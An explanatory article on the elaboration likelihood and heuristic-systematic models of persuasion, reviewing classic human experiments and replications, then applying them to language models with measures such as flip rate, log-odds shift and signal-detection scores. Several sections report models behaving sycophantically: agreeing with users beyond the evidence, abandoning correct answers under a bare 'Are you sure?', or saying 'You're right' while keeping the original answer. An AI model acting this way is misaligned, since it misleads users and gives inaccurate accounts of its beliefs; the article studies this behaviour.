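# Central and peripheral routes to belief change in language models

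## What are the central and peripheral routes to persuasion?

The central and peripheral routes are two ways a message can change what someone believes. On the central route, the recipient weighs the arguments and changes their belief because of the arguments' merits. On the peripheral route, the recipient doesn't weigh the arguments but follows a cue, which is a feature of the message or its setting, such as the speaker's expertise. The distinction comes from social psychology, where researchers developed it independently in two theories around 1980. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built the elaboration likelihood model. Shelly Chaiken built the heuristic-systematic model, in which the central route is called systematic processing and the peripheral route is called heuristic processing. Both theories are about people, but the distinction now matters for language models, the programs behind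 chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also change their answers when someone argues with them, and it matters whether a good reason or an impressive job title caused the change.

### What decides between the routes

By the 1970s, persuasion studies had produced conflicting results. Putting an expert's name to a message raised agreement in some studies, had no effect in others and lowered it in a few, and researchers could not predict which would happen. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) describe this problem in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* and argue that expertise influences people in different ways depending on how much they are thinking about the message. They use "elaboration" to mean the extent to which a person scrutinises the arguments in a message and relates them to what he or she already knows. Elaboration runs along a continuum, from no thought about the arguments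 to full scrutiny of every one. The central route is persuasion towards the high end of this continuum, and the peripheral route is persuasion towards the low end.

Where a person falls on the continuum depends on motivation and ability, and the central route needs both. Motivation rises when the topic affects the person directly, and it is higher in people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on things like background knowledge, a clear message and the absence of distraction. A juror who wants to reach the right verdict but cannot follow the forensic evidence may have to fall back on the witness's credentials. The model therefore predicts that as motivation or ability drops, people scrutinize the arguments less and rely relatively more on cues.

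Petty and Cacioppo distinguish the two routes by what a person thinks about, not just by how hard they think. They compare two students sitting an exam. One knows the material and works out each answer from it. The other doesn't, and chooses "b" because "c" has come up twice already. The second student may be thinking hard, but not about the subject of the question. Similarly, a listener who concludes that a speaker must be honest because he is arguing against his own interests has made a real inference but is still on the peripheral route. Thinking on the central route can also be biased. A couple comparing mortgages can weigh the evidence impartially because they don't care which bank has the better offer. Parents weighing evidence that their children are delinquents will probably think just as hard but much less impartially.

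In the model, the same variable can also serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much the recipient thinks and in which direction, depending on the recipient. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. To a smoker over fifty who worries about tar, the twenty reasons are arguments. To a teenage smoker who wants to look tough, the scenery is an argument, because that smoker cares about image. A teenager who does not smoke may briefly think well of the brand just because the list is long, in which case the reasons serve as a cue.

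The model's last postulate is that, among people who hear the same message and change their minds by the same amount, change through the central route lasts longer, predicts behaviour better and stands up better to later counter-arguments. Petty and Cacioppo explain this mostly in terms of memory. To judge eight arguments, a person has to draw on existing knowledge of the topic repeatedly, which strengthens the links between the new belief and the old ones. Following a cue may require drawing on that knowledge only once. People may also notice that they have thought hard, and so hold the conclusion with more confidence. There are exceptions, because repeating a cue often enough, as advertisers do, can also produce a durable attitude.

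### When both kinds of processing run at once

*A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) proposes that people prefer the least effortful way of reaching a judgement, but also want a certain level of confidence in it, called the sufficiency threshold. They first follow a cue, and stop there if it gives them enough confidence. Otherwise, they examine the arguments if they are able to. Making a decision important can therefore make people think harder by raising the confidence they want, and unsettling them can do so by lowering the confidence they have.

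The low-effort method works through heuristics, simple rules learned from experience, such as "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness." A rule affects a person's judgment only if it comes to mind and they consider it reliable in the case at hand. The theory later added motives other than accuracy. Someone defending a cherished opinion will apply "experts know best" to experts who agree and a different rule to those who disagree. Someone who mainly wants a pleasant conversation will lean towards the other person's view. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (1996) had participants read a balanced essay before an expected discussion with a partner whose opinion they knew. Participants primed to get along with others moved much closer to the partner's side than those primed to be accurate. Both groups listed the same number of thoughts about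 the issue, so the amount of thinking did not show which motive was guiding it.

Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 model allows for mixed cases. It places the two routes on a continuum, with one becoming more important as the other becomes less so, and its concept of "biased elaboration" covers a cue that colours how someone reads the arguments. Chaiken and Ledgerwood therefore overstate the main difference between the theories when they say that the routes in Petty and Cacioppo's model exclude each other, whereas the two processes in their own heuristic-systematic model can run together. But the heuristic-systematic model does say more about mixed cases, distinguishing three patterns. In additivity, the cue and the arguments support the same conclusion, and each contributes to the judgement. In attenuation, they support opposite conclusions, and examining the arguments cancels the effect of the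 cue. In bias, the arguments are ambiguous, and the cue affects the judgement by shaping how the recipient interprets them.

Chaiken and Maheswaran looked for all three in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). Participants read a favourable description of an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a trusted product-testing magazine, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or a mixture of the two. Some participants believed that their opinions would strongly influence whether the machine was sold in their own area. The others believed that their opinions would be a few among many and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

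For participants with little at stake, only the source affected attitudes. For those with a lot at stake, the result depended on the text. When source and arguments conflicted, as when *Consumer Reports* gave weak arguments, only the arguments had an effect (attenuation). When they agreed, both did (additivity). When the arguments were mixed, participants who believed they were reading *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the machine than those who believed they were reading the pamphlet, and these thoughts influenced their attitudes (bias). These participants had examined the arguments, but the source affected how they interpreted them. The bias result makes it hard to classify every change of mind as either central or peripheral, because a person in that condition can give sincere, detailed reasons that the source helped to shape.

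People can also scrutinize a cue itself. In another experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood report, Darke and colleagues (1998) told students that 80 percent of their peers supported or opposed a new exam policy, but gave no arguments. A poll of 1,000 swayed students more than a poll of ten if the policy would affect them, while the two polls swayed other students equally. Sample size is a good reason to trust one poll over another, which suggests a complication in the two-route scheme, since cues are often evidence too.

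### Likeable speakers and long lists

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports the first experiments designed to test the heuristic-systematic model. The larger one involved 207 students at the University of Massachusetts, 183 of whom were included in the analysis. Each student read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then argued for an unpopular position. The position was either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters, and the administrator gave either two or six arguments for it. Half the students expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to form a correct opinion about it. The others expected to discuss a different topic.

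Students who expected a discussion changed their opinions more when they read six arguments than when they read two, but the administrator's likeability made no significant difference to them. The other students changed their opinions more when the administrator was likeable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. The supporting measures mostly fit the theory. Students who expected the discussion spent longer reading and recalled more arguments. Their change of opinion also correlated with their thoughts about the message, while there was almost no such correlation among the other students.

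About ten days later, an experimenter posing as a campus pollster telephoned the students and asked for their opinions again. Among students who had expected a discussion, opinion change held roughly steady, going from 2.48 to 2.78 points on a 15-point scale for the likeable administrator and from 1.88 to 1.54 for the unlikeable one. Among those who had not expected a discussion, it fell significantly for the likeable administrator, from 2.59 to 1.65. For the unlikeable administrator, it had been small at first (1.18) and barely changed. These results fit the claim about lasting change, though a single telephone call after ten days is a modest test of durability.

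The statistical evidence for the main result is weaker than the summary suggests. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. Showing that requires a test of the interaction, meaning whether the size of one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Chaiken tested both interactions that the theory implied, and neither was close to significant (p = .24 and .25). The results were also uneven among students who expected the discussion. Likeability made little difference to them when there were six arguments, but when there were only two, the likeable administrator moved opinion by 2.20 points and the unlikeable one by 0.48. Chaiken later suggests that motivated readers may turn to the source when the arguments are not enough to settle the matter, which fits these numbers.

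The second experiment tested the speaker's likeability against the number of arguments. Eighty students in Toronto read either five arguments from an unlikeable speaker or one from a likeable speaker, about a change that the university might adopt soon or only several years later. Here the interaction was significant. When the change was distant, the likeable speaker with one argument was much more persuasive, by 4.68 points to 2.18. When it was close, the unlikeable speaker with five arguments was slightly more persuasive, by 3.73 to 2.78, but this difference was too small to be reliable.

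Both experiments have a deeper problem, which Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) point out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. A reader can notice that there are six arguments without evaluating any of them. "This side has a lot to say for itself" is as shallow a cue as "I like this man", so the motivated students may have switched from one cue to another without ever taking the central route. Chaiken's own theory includes the number of arguments among the cues. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) later varied both the number and the quality of arguments, and found that more arguments persuaded uninvolved participants more, almost regardless of quality, while involved participants responded only to strong arguments.

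### Expertise against argument quality

The remedy, used in the 1981 experiment, was to hold the number of arguments fixed and vary their quality, meaning how well the reasons support the conclusion. Petty and colleagues recruited 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. They told the students that the new chancellor was collecting policy proposals, which might be broadcast on campus radio, and that the psychology department was helping to rate the recordings for sound quality. Each student then listened over headphones to one man reading a proposal few students like, which was to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

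The experiment varied three factors, each with two levels, and included all eight combinations. This 2 × 2 × 2 factorial design lets the experimenter separate the effect of each factor from the others.

To vary involvement, the experimenters told half the students that the changes would come the following year, soon enough to affect them, and the other half that they would come in ten years, too late to affect them. To vary expertise, they told half the students that the proposal was based on a report by a class at a local high school, and the other half that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. To vary argument quality, they used a strong and a weak version of the message, equally long and with eight arguments each. The strong version gave statistics and data, such as evidence that similar exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other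 universities. The weak version gave opinions and anecdotes, such as one about the author's friend, who had taken the exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The experimenters chose the arguments by pretesting which ones drew favourable thoughts and which drew objections.

Afterwards the students rated the exam proposal on two measures, which the experimenters standardised and averaged. A score of zero is the overall average, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

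| Involvement | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | .64 | .61 |
| High | Weak | −.38 | −.58 |
| Low | Strong | .40 | −.12 |
| Low | Weak | .25 | −.64 |

Among students whom the exam would affect, attitudes averaged about 0.63 after strong arguments and −0.48 after weak ones, a difference of about 1.1 units. They averaged 0.13 when the source was the expert and 0.02 when it was the high-school class, a difference of about 0.12. Among students whom the exam would not affect, attitudes averaged 0.14 after strong arguments and about −0.20 after weak ones, a difference of 0.34. They averaged about 0.33 with the expert and −0.38 with the class, a difference of 0.71. Moving the exam date from ten years away to next year roughly tripled the effect of argument quality and reduced the effect of the source to about a sixth.

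The evidence for two routes is that involvement increased the effect of argument quality and reduced the effect of source expertise. Both interactions were significant, the one with quality at p < .02 and the one with expertise only just, at p < .05. Averaged over all the students, the effects of quality (0.72) and source (about 0.41) were both highly significant, but a single process that always gave arguments and source fixed weights would also produce these main effects. If involvement had simply made people listen more closely to everything, including the introduction that named the source, both effects should have grown. To explain why one grew while the other shrank, a theory needs something that trades the two off against each other.

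The experiment was small, with 145 students split across eight conditions, or about eighteen in each. A further 18 students, surveyed about two years later without hearing any message, averaged −.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam that would affect them differed reliably from that baseline. The experiment therefore shows that uninvolved students favoured the expert's proposal over the high-school class's, but it does not firmly show that the expert persuaded them. The uninvolved students also did not wholly ignore the arguments. When the source was the high-school class, strong arguments did about half a unit better than weak ones, though that difference was not statistically reliable.

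As a check on the experiment, Petty and colleagues asked the students how qualified the author was. The students rated the Carnegie Commission 6.8 out of 11 and the high-school class 5.7. Argument quality affected these ratings more than the author's credentials did. Students who had heard strong arguments rated the author 7.6, and those who had heard weak ones 4.9. The design separated the cue from the arguments, but the students evidently judged the author's expertise partly by the arguments.

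### How the theory has fared

The most tested prediction is that argument quality matters more when people think more. According to Simply Psychology, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 134 effects from experiments that crossed strong and weak arguments with conditions favouring one route or the other. Strong arguments had a larger advantage under central processing, as the theory predicts. The advantage was smaller in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. These results are good support for one half of the pattern in the table, but the analysis did not test the other half, that the source matters less when people think more.

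The effect of involvement also depends on which kind the experimenter creates, so "high involvement" alone doesn't fully specify a condition. An earlier meta-analysis by Johnson and Eagly (1989), *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, found that people were harder to persuade when their enduring values were at stake than when they were uninvolved, but that involvement through practical outcomes, such as an exam next year, could make people easier to persuade.

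Large replications have found weaker evidence for two routes. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) tested ten known psychological effects in twenty student participant pools in the United States and Canada. One of the ten came from a study by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983), in which argument quality mattered more to people with a high need for cognition. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the 2,365 participants found strong arguments clearly more convincing than weak ones, but the interaction with need for cognition, which would support the existence of two routes, was not reliably different from zero.

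Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had departed from good practice in several ways, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of those complaints. They found the interaction with their improved procedure but not with the Many Labs procedure. The replicators then repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) report that the interaction appeared under the improved procedure but was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated. The variation in attitudes it explained was about one fortieth of the variation the statistical model left unexplained. They could not confirm that the improved procedure worked better than the old one (p = .135), though they still recommend using it, with large samples.

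The interaction is probably real but small, at least when need for cognition stands in for the amount of thinking. The replications measured this personality trait instead of varying the date on a policy proposal, and they did not compare an expert source with a high-school class. They therefore don't directly test the 1981 result, which comes from an influential and well-designed study of 145 people. Anyone who borrows the design should plan for an interaction far smaller than the one in the table.

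Some critics object that the theory can be made to fit almost any result, because one variable can be an argument, a cue or a source of bias, and a researcher can choose the role afterwards. Simply Psychology adds that studies often infer the amount of elaboration from the effect of argument quality, which elaboration is supposed to explain. The 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues is open to this criticism, because its only direct measure of mental work, the number of arguments students could recall, showed no effect of involvement. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) deny that there are two routes at all. In their unimodel, people reason in the same if-then way from whatever information they have, and the classic experiments were misleading because the cues were short and easy while the arguments were long and hard. They argue that if people have to learn about a source's expertise from a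 résumé several pages long, it will sway only those willing to work through it. If they are right, the reversal in the table comes from the difficulty of the material. The 1981 experiment cannot rule that out, because its source was described in one sentence and its arguments filled a recording.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous body of writing, which gives it its command of language and most of its knowledge. In post-training, they adjust it further, using example answers and ratings from people or other programs, so that it follows instructions and responds helpfully. Many current models write a reasoning trace,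 which is text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. The trace is generated in the same way as the answer, and it may leave out things that influenced that answer. Experimenters cannot directly observe any opinion a model may have, so experiments on persuasion measure its stated belief, which is the answer, rating or probability it gives when asked whether something is true. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user beyond what the evidence supports. Post-training can encourage it, since people who rate answers often prefer the ones that agree with them.

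## What would the two routes mean in a language model?

Petty and Cacioppo define the routes by what a person is thinking about. This is hard to establish for a language model, partly because its reasoning trace may omit what changed its answer. Defining the routes by behaviour alone avoids this problem. A model updates centrally to the extent that its belief shift depends on argument quality when the cues stay the same, and peripherally to the extent that the shift depends on the cues when argument quality stays the same.

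Suppose a message argues that a bridge is unsafe. The argument is either strong or weak, and its author is either a structural engineer or a first-year student. If the model's probability that the bridge is unsafe rises by 30 percentage points after the strong argument and by 5 after the weak one, regardless of the author, then the quality effect is 25 points, the cue effect is zero, and the updating is wholly central. If the probability rises by 30 points when the engineer wrote the message and by 5 when the student did, regardless of the argument's strength, the updating is wholly peripheral. Most models will presumably show some of both, so it makes more sense to report the two effects than to sort models into two types.

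This definition doesn't require a model to have feelings or make an effort. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a simple program that chooses between three policy proposals. It changes its choice only when new information shows that another proposal better fits the values they gave it, so flattery and credentials have no effect. The program feels nothing and makes no effort, but it counts as a purely central updater. "Belief" need only mean stated belief, as it does in *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025).

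The definition is reliable only to the extent that the experimenter controls argument quality. In the 1981 exam experiment, the strong arguments contained statistics and the weak ones contained anecdotes, so a model that simply responded to numbers would appear to use the central route.

The definition also allows one route to involve several mechanisms, because it describes a pattern of behaviour. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a user's stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" work through different sets of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Both count as peripheral because both are cues.

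### Substitutes for involvement

Petty and colleagues could strengthen the quality effect and weaken the cue effect in students by moving the date of the exam, but that doesn't carry over to a model. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* defines this kind of involvement as a motivational state that arises when an attitude affects a person's ability to attain desirable outcomes. The exam doesn't affect a model in this way because the model won't take it. Thinking doesn't tire a model either, and a standard model does about the same amount of calculation for each piece of a word it produces, whether the question is easy or hard. Other parts of the theory carry over more easily. A model may lack the knowledge to judge an argument, and it may have learned something like "experts know best" from human writing, in which experts are usually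 right about their own subjects.

An experimenter could instead vary reasoning length, because a model that writes more before answering also calculates more. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions, responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and limited how much the model could write before its final answer. Raising the limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) increased the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B corrected from 12.3% to 43.2%. The share of right answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

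So length matters, but probably not in the way involvement does. Lee's challenge contained no argument, so the model could only re-examine the question and its own answer, which is different from weighing someone else's case. A model can also use the extra words to defend a conclusion that the cue has already settled, as parents may when they think hard about evidence against their children. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers (2026)* reports that reasoning reduces sycophancy but can mask it.

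A crowded context, meaning a prompt full of unrelated material, would imitate a distraction such as a noisy room, but not a personal stake such as an exam next year. Crowding could also do more damage to an argument than to a job title simply because an argument may run to several paragraphs and a job title takes up one line. Kruglanski and Thompson raised much the same objection to the classic experiments on people.

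Stating the importance of the task, for instance by writing that lives depend on the answer, is the closest equivalent to the 1981 manipulation. But the sentence doesn't give the model a stake in the answer, and it may have no effect. When Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the share of right answers it abandoned went from 7.9% to 7.3%, no measurable difference. Or the sentence may make the model more or less willing to change its answer in general. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave models a position on an ethics case, told them how open-minded to be, and showed them a counter-argument. Models told to be more open-minded gave up their positions more often, both those that had lost an earlier debate and those that had won one.

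Any substitute an experimenter picks needs a check that doesn't rely on the quality effect, to avoid the circularity that critics find in the human studies.

### Belief, agreement and compliance

When a model gives way to a user, it may have changed its stated belief, only voiced agreement, or only done what the user asked. Psychologists have long distinguished belief from agreement. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman recalls that his doctoral research, published in 1953, compared schoolchildren's public conformity to a persuasive message with their private acceptance of it, as shown by a later questionnaire.

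In language models, the gap between conceding and changing an answer can be wide. After Lee's bare challenge, the open model OLMo-2 7B conceded with phrases like "You're right" and then repeated its original answer on about 80% of the questions it had answered correctly. A scorer who read only the opening words would have counted all of these as changed answers.

A model might also change its answer only because the user will see it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this on four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It added a user's false belief to factual questions and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The false belief moved answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which is decent evidence that the models were not changing their answers only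 because the user would see them. However, the instructions in both conditions also said that the score depended only on correctness, which may have removed the incentive to please the user.

Compliance, which Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) define in *Social Influence* as acquiescence to a request, is different again because it doesn't require a change of belief. The distinction matters because researchers who test persuasion on language models often borrow the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social validation, liking, authority and scarcity. Cialdini drew up the list by observing salespeople, fund raisers and others who make a living by getting people to say yes (Rhoads and Cialdini, *The Business of Influence*). The evidence for the principles also concerns compliance. In a 1971 experiment by Regan, people who had received a bottle of cola from a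 stranger later bought more raffle tickets from him, whether or not they liked him. They were repaying a favour, and need not have changed their beliefs about the raffle to do so.

Authority belongs partly to each route. Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish authority based on expertise from authority based on a position in a hierarchy. A toxicologist's opinion gives a model some reason to think a substance is poisonous. An order from the head of a company gives it a reason to write a press release, but no reason to think the press release is true.

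Models treat requests differently from questions. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far the belief a model expresses follows the belief its user seems to hold. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. When users discussed a claim in conversation, the leading models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (Z.ai's GLM-5.2). When users instead assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. The study included only tasks in which accuracy clearly mattered, so harmless requests for fiction or one-sided essays do not explain the rise. Researchers studying belief should therefore ask the model whether the claim is true, separately from any task.

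### Measuring a change of belief

The simplest measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = answers that change to the urged answer ÷ all initial answers

It misses any movement that stops short of a new answer, such as a fall in confidence from 90% to 55%. It also lumps good changes with bad ones. Lee therefore reports a correction rate (wrong answers put right) and a cave rate (right answers abandoned), and shows how they combine when the model starts with accuracy *a*:

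change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × correction rate − *a* × cave rate

With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6). A model with the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 90% would have lost 7.9 points, because it would have had more right answers to abandon. A drop in accuracy after pushback is therefore a poor measure of how easily a model gives in.

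The shift in log-odds captures smaller movements. If the model gives the urged answer probability *p*₀ before the message and *p*₁ after it, then:

shift = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Botas and colleagues prefer the log-odds scale because a rise from 50% to 55% is trivial, while a rise from 95% to 99% takes the odds from 19 to 1 up to 99 to 1. In log-odds, the two shifts are 0.20 and 1.65.

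Atwell and colleagues use the same scale to measure how much a model's shift depends on whose opinion it is given. They compare a prompt that contains no opinion with prompts that attribute the opinion to a named third party or to the user. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.40 towards the user's opinion, and 0.32 of that shift also appeared when the opinion was a third party's. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, shifted by 0.55 towards the user's opinion but slightly away from the third party's, so its shift depended entirely on the opinion being the user's.

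Experimenters can take the probabilities from the model's calculation of the next word. Many commercial models do not expose these numbers, so experimenters ask the model to state its confidence instead, and the wording of the question affects the result. Atwell and colleagues asked some questions directly and others in the form "If we were to ask you 10 times, how many times would you say" it was true. They compared the replies with the probabilities that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives when applied to each model's other estimates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.31 for the direct form and 0.43 for the "10 times" form.

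### Discrimination and threshold

None of these measures alone can distinguish a model that accepts good challenges from one that accepts every challenge. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, supplies two numbers that can. Let *H* be the share of correct challenges that a model accepts, and *F* the share of wrong ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

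discrimination: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A higher *d′* means that the model separates correct challenges from wrong ones better. A higher *c* means that it accepts fewer challenges of either kind. Here are two invented models:

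| Model | Correct challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | Discrimination *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |

B would score better than A on a sycophancy test that used only wrong challenges, because B gives in to 20% of them and A gives in to 50%. But B also rejects half of the corrections it should accept, so it resists challenges more than A does without being any better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

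A model that resists suggestions more can also discriminate less between their sources. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. If the trustworthy source counts as the better challenge, *d′* is about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet, so by that standard Opus was both more stubborn and less discerning. Half of the suggestions from each source were wrong, so *d′* here measures how well each model distinguished between the sources, not between correct and incorrect suggestions.

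The threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Represented but misread (2026)*, models judged whether texts were AI-written after reading that either 20% or 80% of them were. In the 14 comparisons where the models didn't give nearly every text the same answer, the stated share reliably changed the threshold in all 14 and discrimination in only 3. Comparing two models' thresholds therefore requires giving both the same prompt. If a model accepts all or none of the challenges of one kind, z is infinite. The usual remedy, given in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed (2026)*, is to add a half to the number accepted and one to the number of challenges, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

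A high *d′* still doesn't prove central updating. With Lee's correction and cave rates as rough stand-ins for *H* and *F*, Qwen3-4B's *d′* rises from about 0.2 with the short limit to 0.9 with the long one. The challenge had the same wording every time, so the improvement came from what the model could work out about the question by itself, not from telling good arguments from bad. To isolate the central route, an experimenter has to compare strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion, and include false conclusions.

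## When is it reasonable to follow a cue?

A belief that changes through the peripheral route can still be correct. A patient who can't read a heart scan does better to accept the cardiologist's reading than to trust their own. A language model that thinks a bridge is more likely to be unsafe because a structural engineer wrote the warning may be doing something similar, since structural engineers are right about bridges more often than first-year students are. The quality effect and the cue effect measure what moved the model's answer, but whether it should have moved, and how far, depends on how reliable the source is.

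### What a source's word is worth

Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is A, and the only alternative is B. Its odds for A are 9 to 1. A source then says that the answer is B. If the source gets such questions right 80% of the time, it says "B" in 80% of the cases where B is right and in 20% of the cases where A is right. Its statement is four times as probable if B is right as it is if A is right. Statisticians call this figure, 4, the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

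new odds for B = old odds for B × likelihood ratio

The odds for A therefore fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which puts A at 69%. The model should become much less sure, but it should still answer A. If the source is right 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the odds for A fall to 9:19. That puts A at 32%, so the model should switch.

It is rational for a model to switch to a source's answer only when the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. The same threshold holds for questions with more than two options if the model spreads its remaining doubt evenly over the other options and the source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones. The threshold also assumes that the model is right nine times in ten when it is 90% sure, and that the source has its own grounds for its answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure of A on a two-option question, and a source that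 is right 80% of the time says B. The model's confidence in A should fall to 69%. A second independent source that is equally reliable and also says B would lower it to 36%, but if one source only repeats the other, it should stay at 69%.

The flip rate cannot tell a model that correctly goes from 90% to 69% from one that ignores the source.

A compliment or favour from the user is about as probable when the user is wrong as when the user is right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should not change a model's belief. "Are you sure?" is less clear. If users challenge wrong answers twice as often as right ones, the question has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should lower a model's confidence in its answer from 90% to 82%. Lee challenged every answer, right or wrong, so the challenge carried no information, but the models could not have inferred this.

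Experiments on deference to experts rarely allow this kind of scoring. The prompts in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), for instance, range from "one source suggests" to "according to the verified source", but none gives the source's track record. An experimenter who states the track record can calculate how much the model should change its belief.

### When the source also gives an argument

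Logic textbooks list "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. But "this drug is safe, because fifty studies have found no side effects" has the same form and is quite a good argument. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) explain the difference with likelihood ratios. Fifty studies would probably have found side effects if there were any, whereas nobody would have disproved ghosts whether or not they exist.

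Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, extend this account to the person giving the argument. They treat the source as either reliable or unreliable, and average over the two possibilities:

P(report | claim true) = P(report | claim true, source reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim true, source unreliable) × P(unreliable)

Repeating the sum on the assumption that the claim is false gives a second probability. Dividing the first probability by the second gives one likelihood ratio that covers both the source and the content.

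One consequence is a limit on how far evidence from a doubtful source can raise a belief. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise reports at random, like a coin toss. Evidence that would raise a belief from 50% to 90% if it came from a fully reliable source then raises it to only 74%. Evidence that would raise it to 99% raises it to 79%, and even conclusive evidence can't raise it past 80%. This limit is reasonable when the reader has to take the evidence on trust, as with a report that fifty experiments took place, but it doesn't apply to a proof that the reader can check line by line.

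Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. Dave had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, and combining *Science* with fifty experiments raised them by more than the two separate effects would predict (p < .01).

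In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink works, before and after reading one of three messages from a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The source made a reliable difference only to the middling message, which relied on endorsements from athletes, and not to the strong message, which gave test results, or the very weak one, which praised the bubbles. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with Bayes' rule, because the effect of a better source can grow or shrink with the strength of the argument, depending on how strong the belief already is. But that flexibility makes the prediction hard to disprove, and their rating scale was too coarse to recover the students' likelihood ratios. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people don't simply add the effect of the source to that of the argument, but weaker evidence that they give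 each the right weight.

A cue effect alone does not prove that a language model is reasoning poorly. A model that reasons well should respond to both the source and the argument, and should rely on the source most when it can't check the facts itself.

### One kind of evidence or two?

If a cue can be evidence, the two routes may really be one, as Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue in *Persuasion by a Single Route*. In their unimodel, evidence is any information that a person already believes to be linked to a conclusion. They imagine Dr Smith, a noted environmental specialist, who argues that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. Two listeners each conclude that freon should be banned by applying a general rule to a particular fact. One believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, and accepts Smith's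 claim that freon destroys it. The other has no view on the ozone layer but believes that experts are right, and knows that Smith is an expert.

Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller. A particular caplet may contain a bigger dose than a particular tablet, but the drug works the same way in both. Similarly, one piece of evidence may be longer, more relevant or easier to recall than another, and these properties determine how much it persuades and how much effort it takes to process. They see no reason why cues as a class should differ from arguments as a class in any of these properties. For example, scripture may be more relevant to a devout reader than a flawless secular argument.

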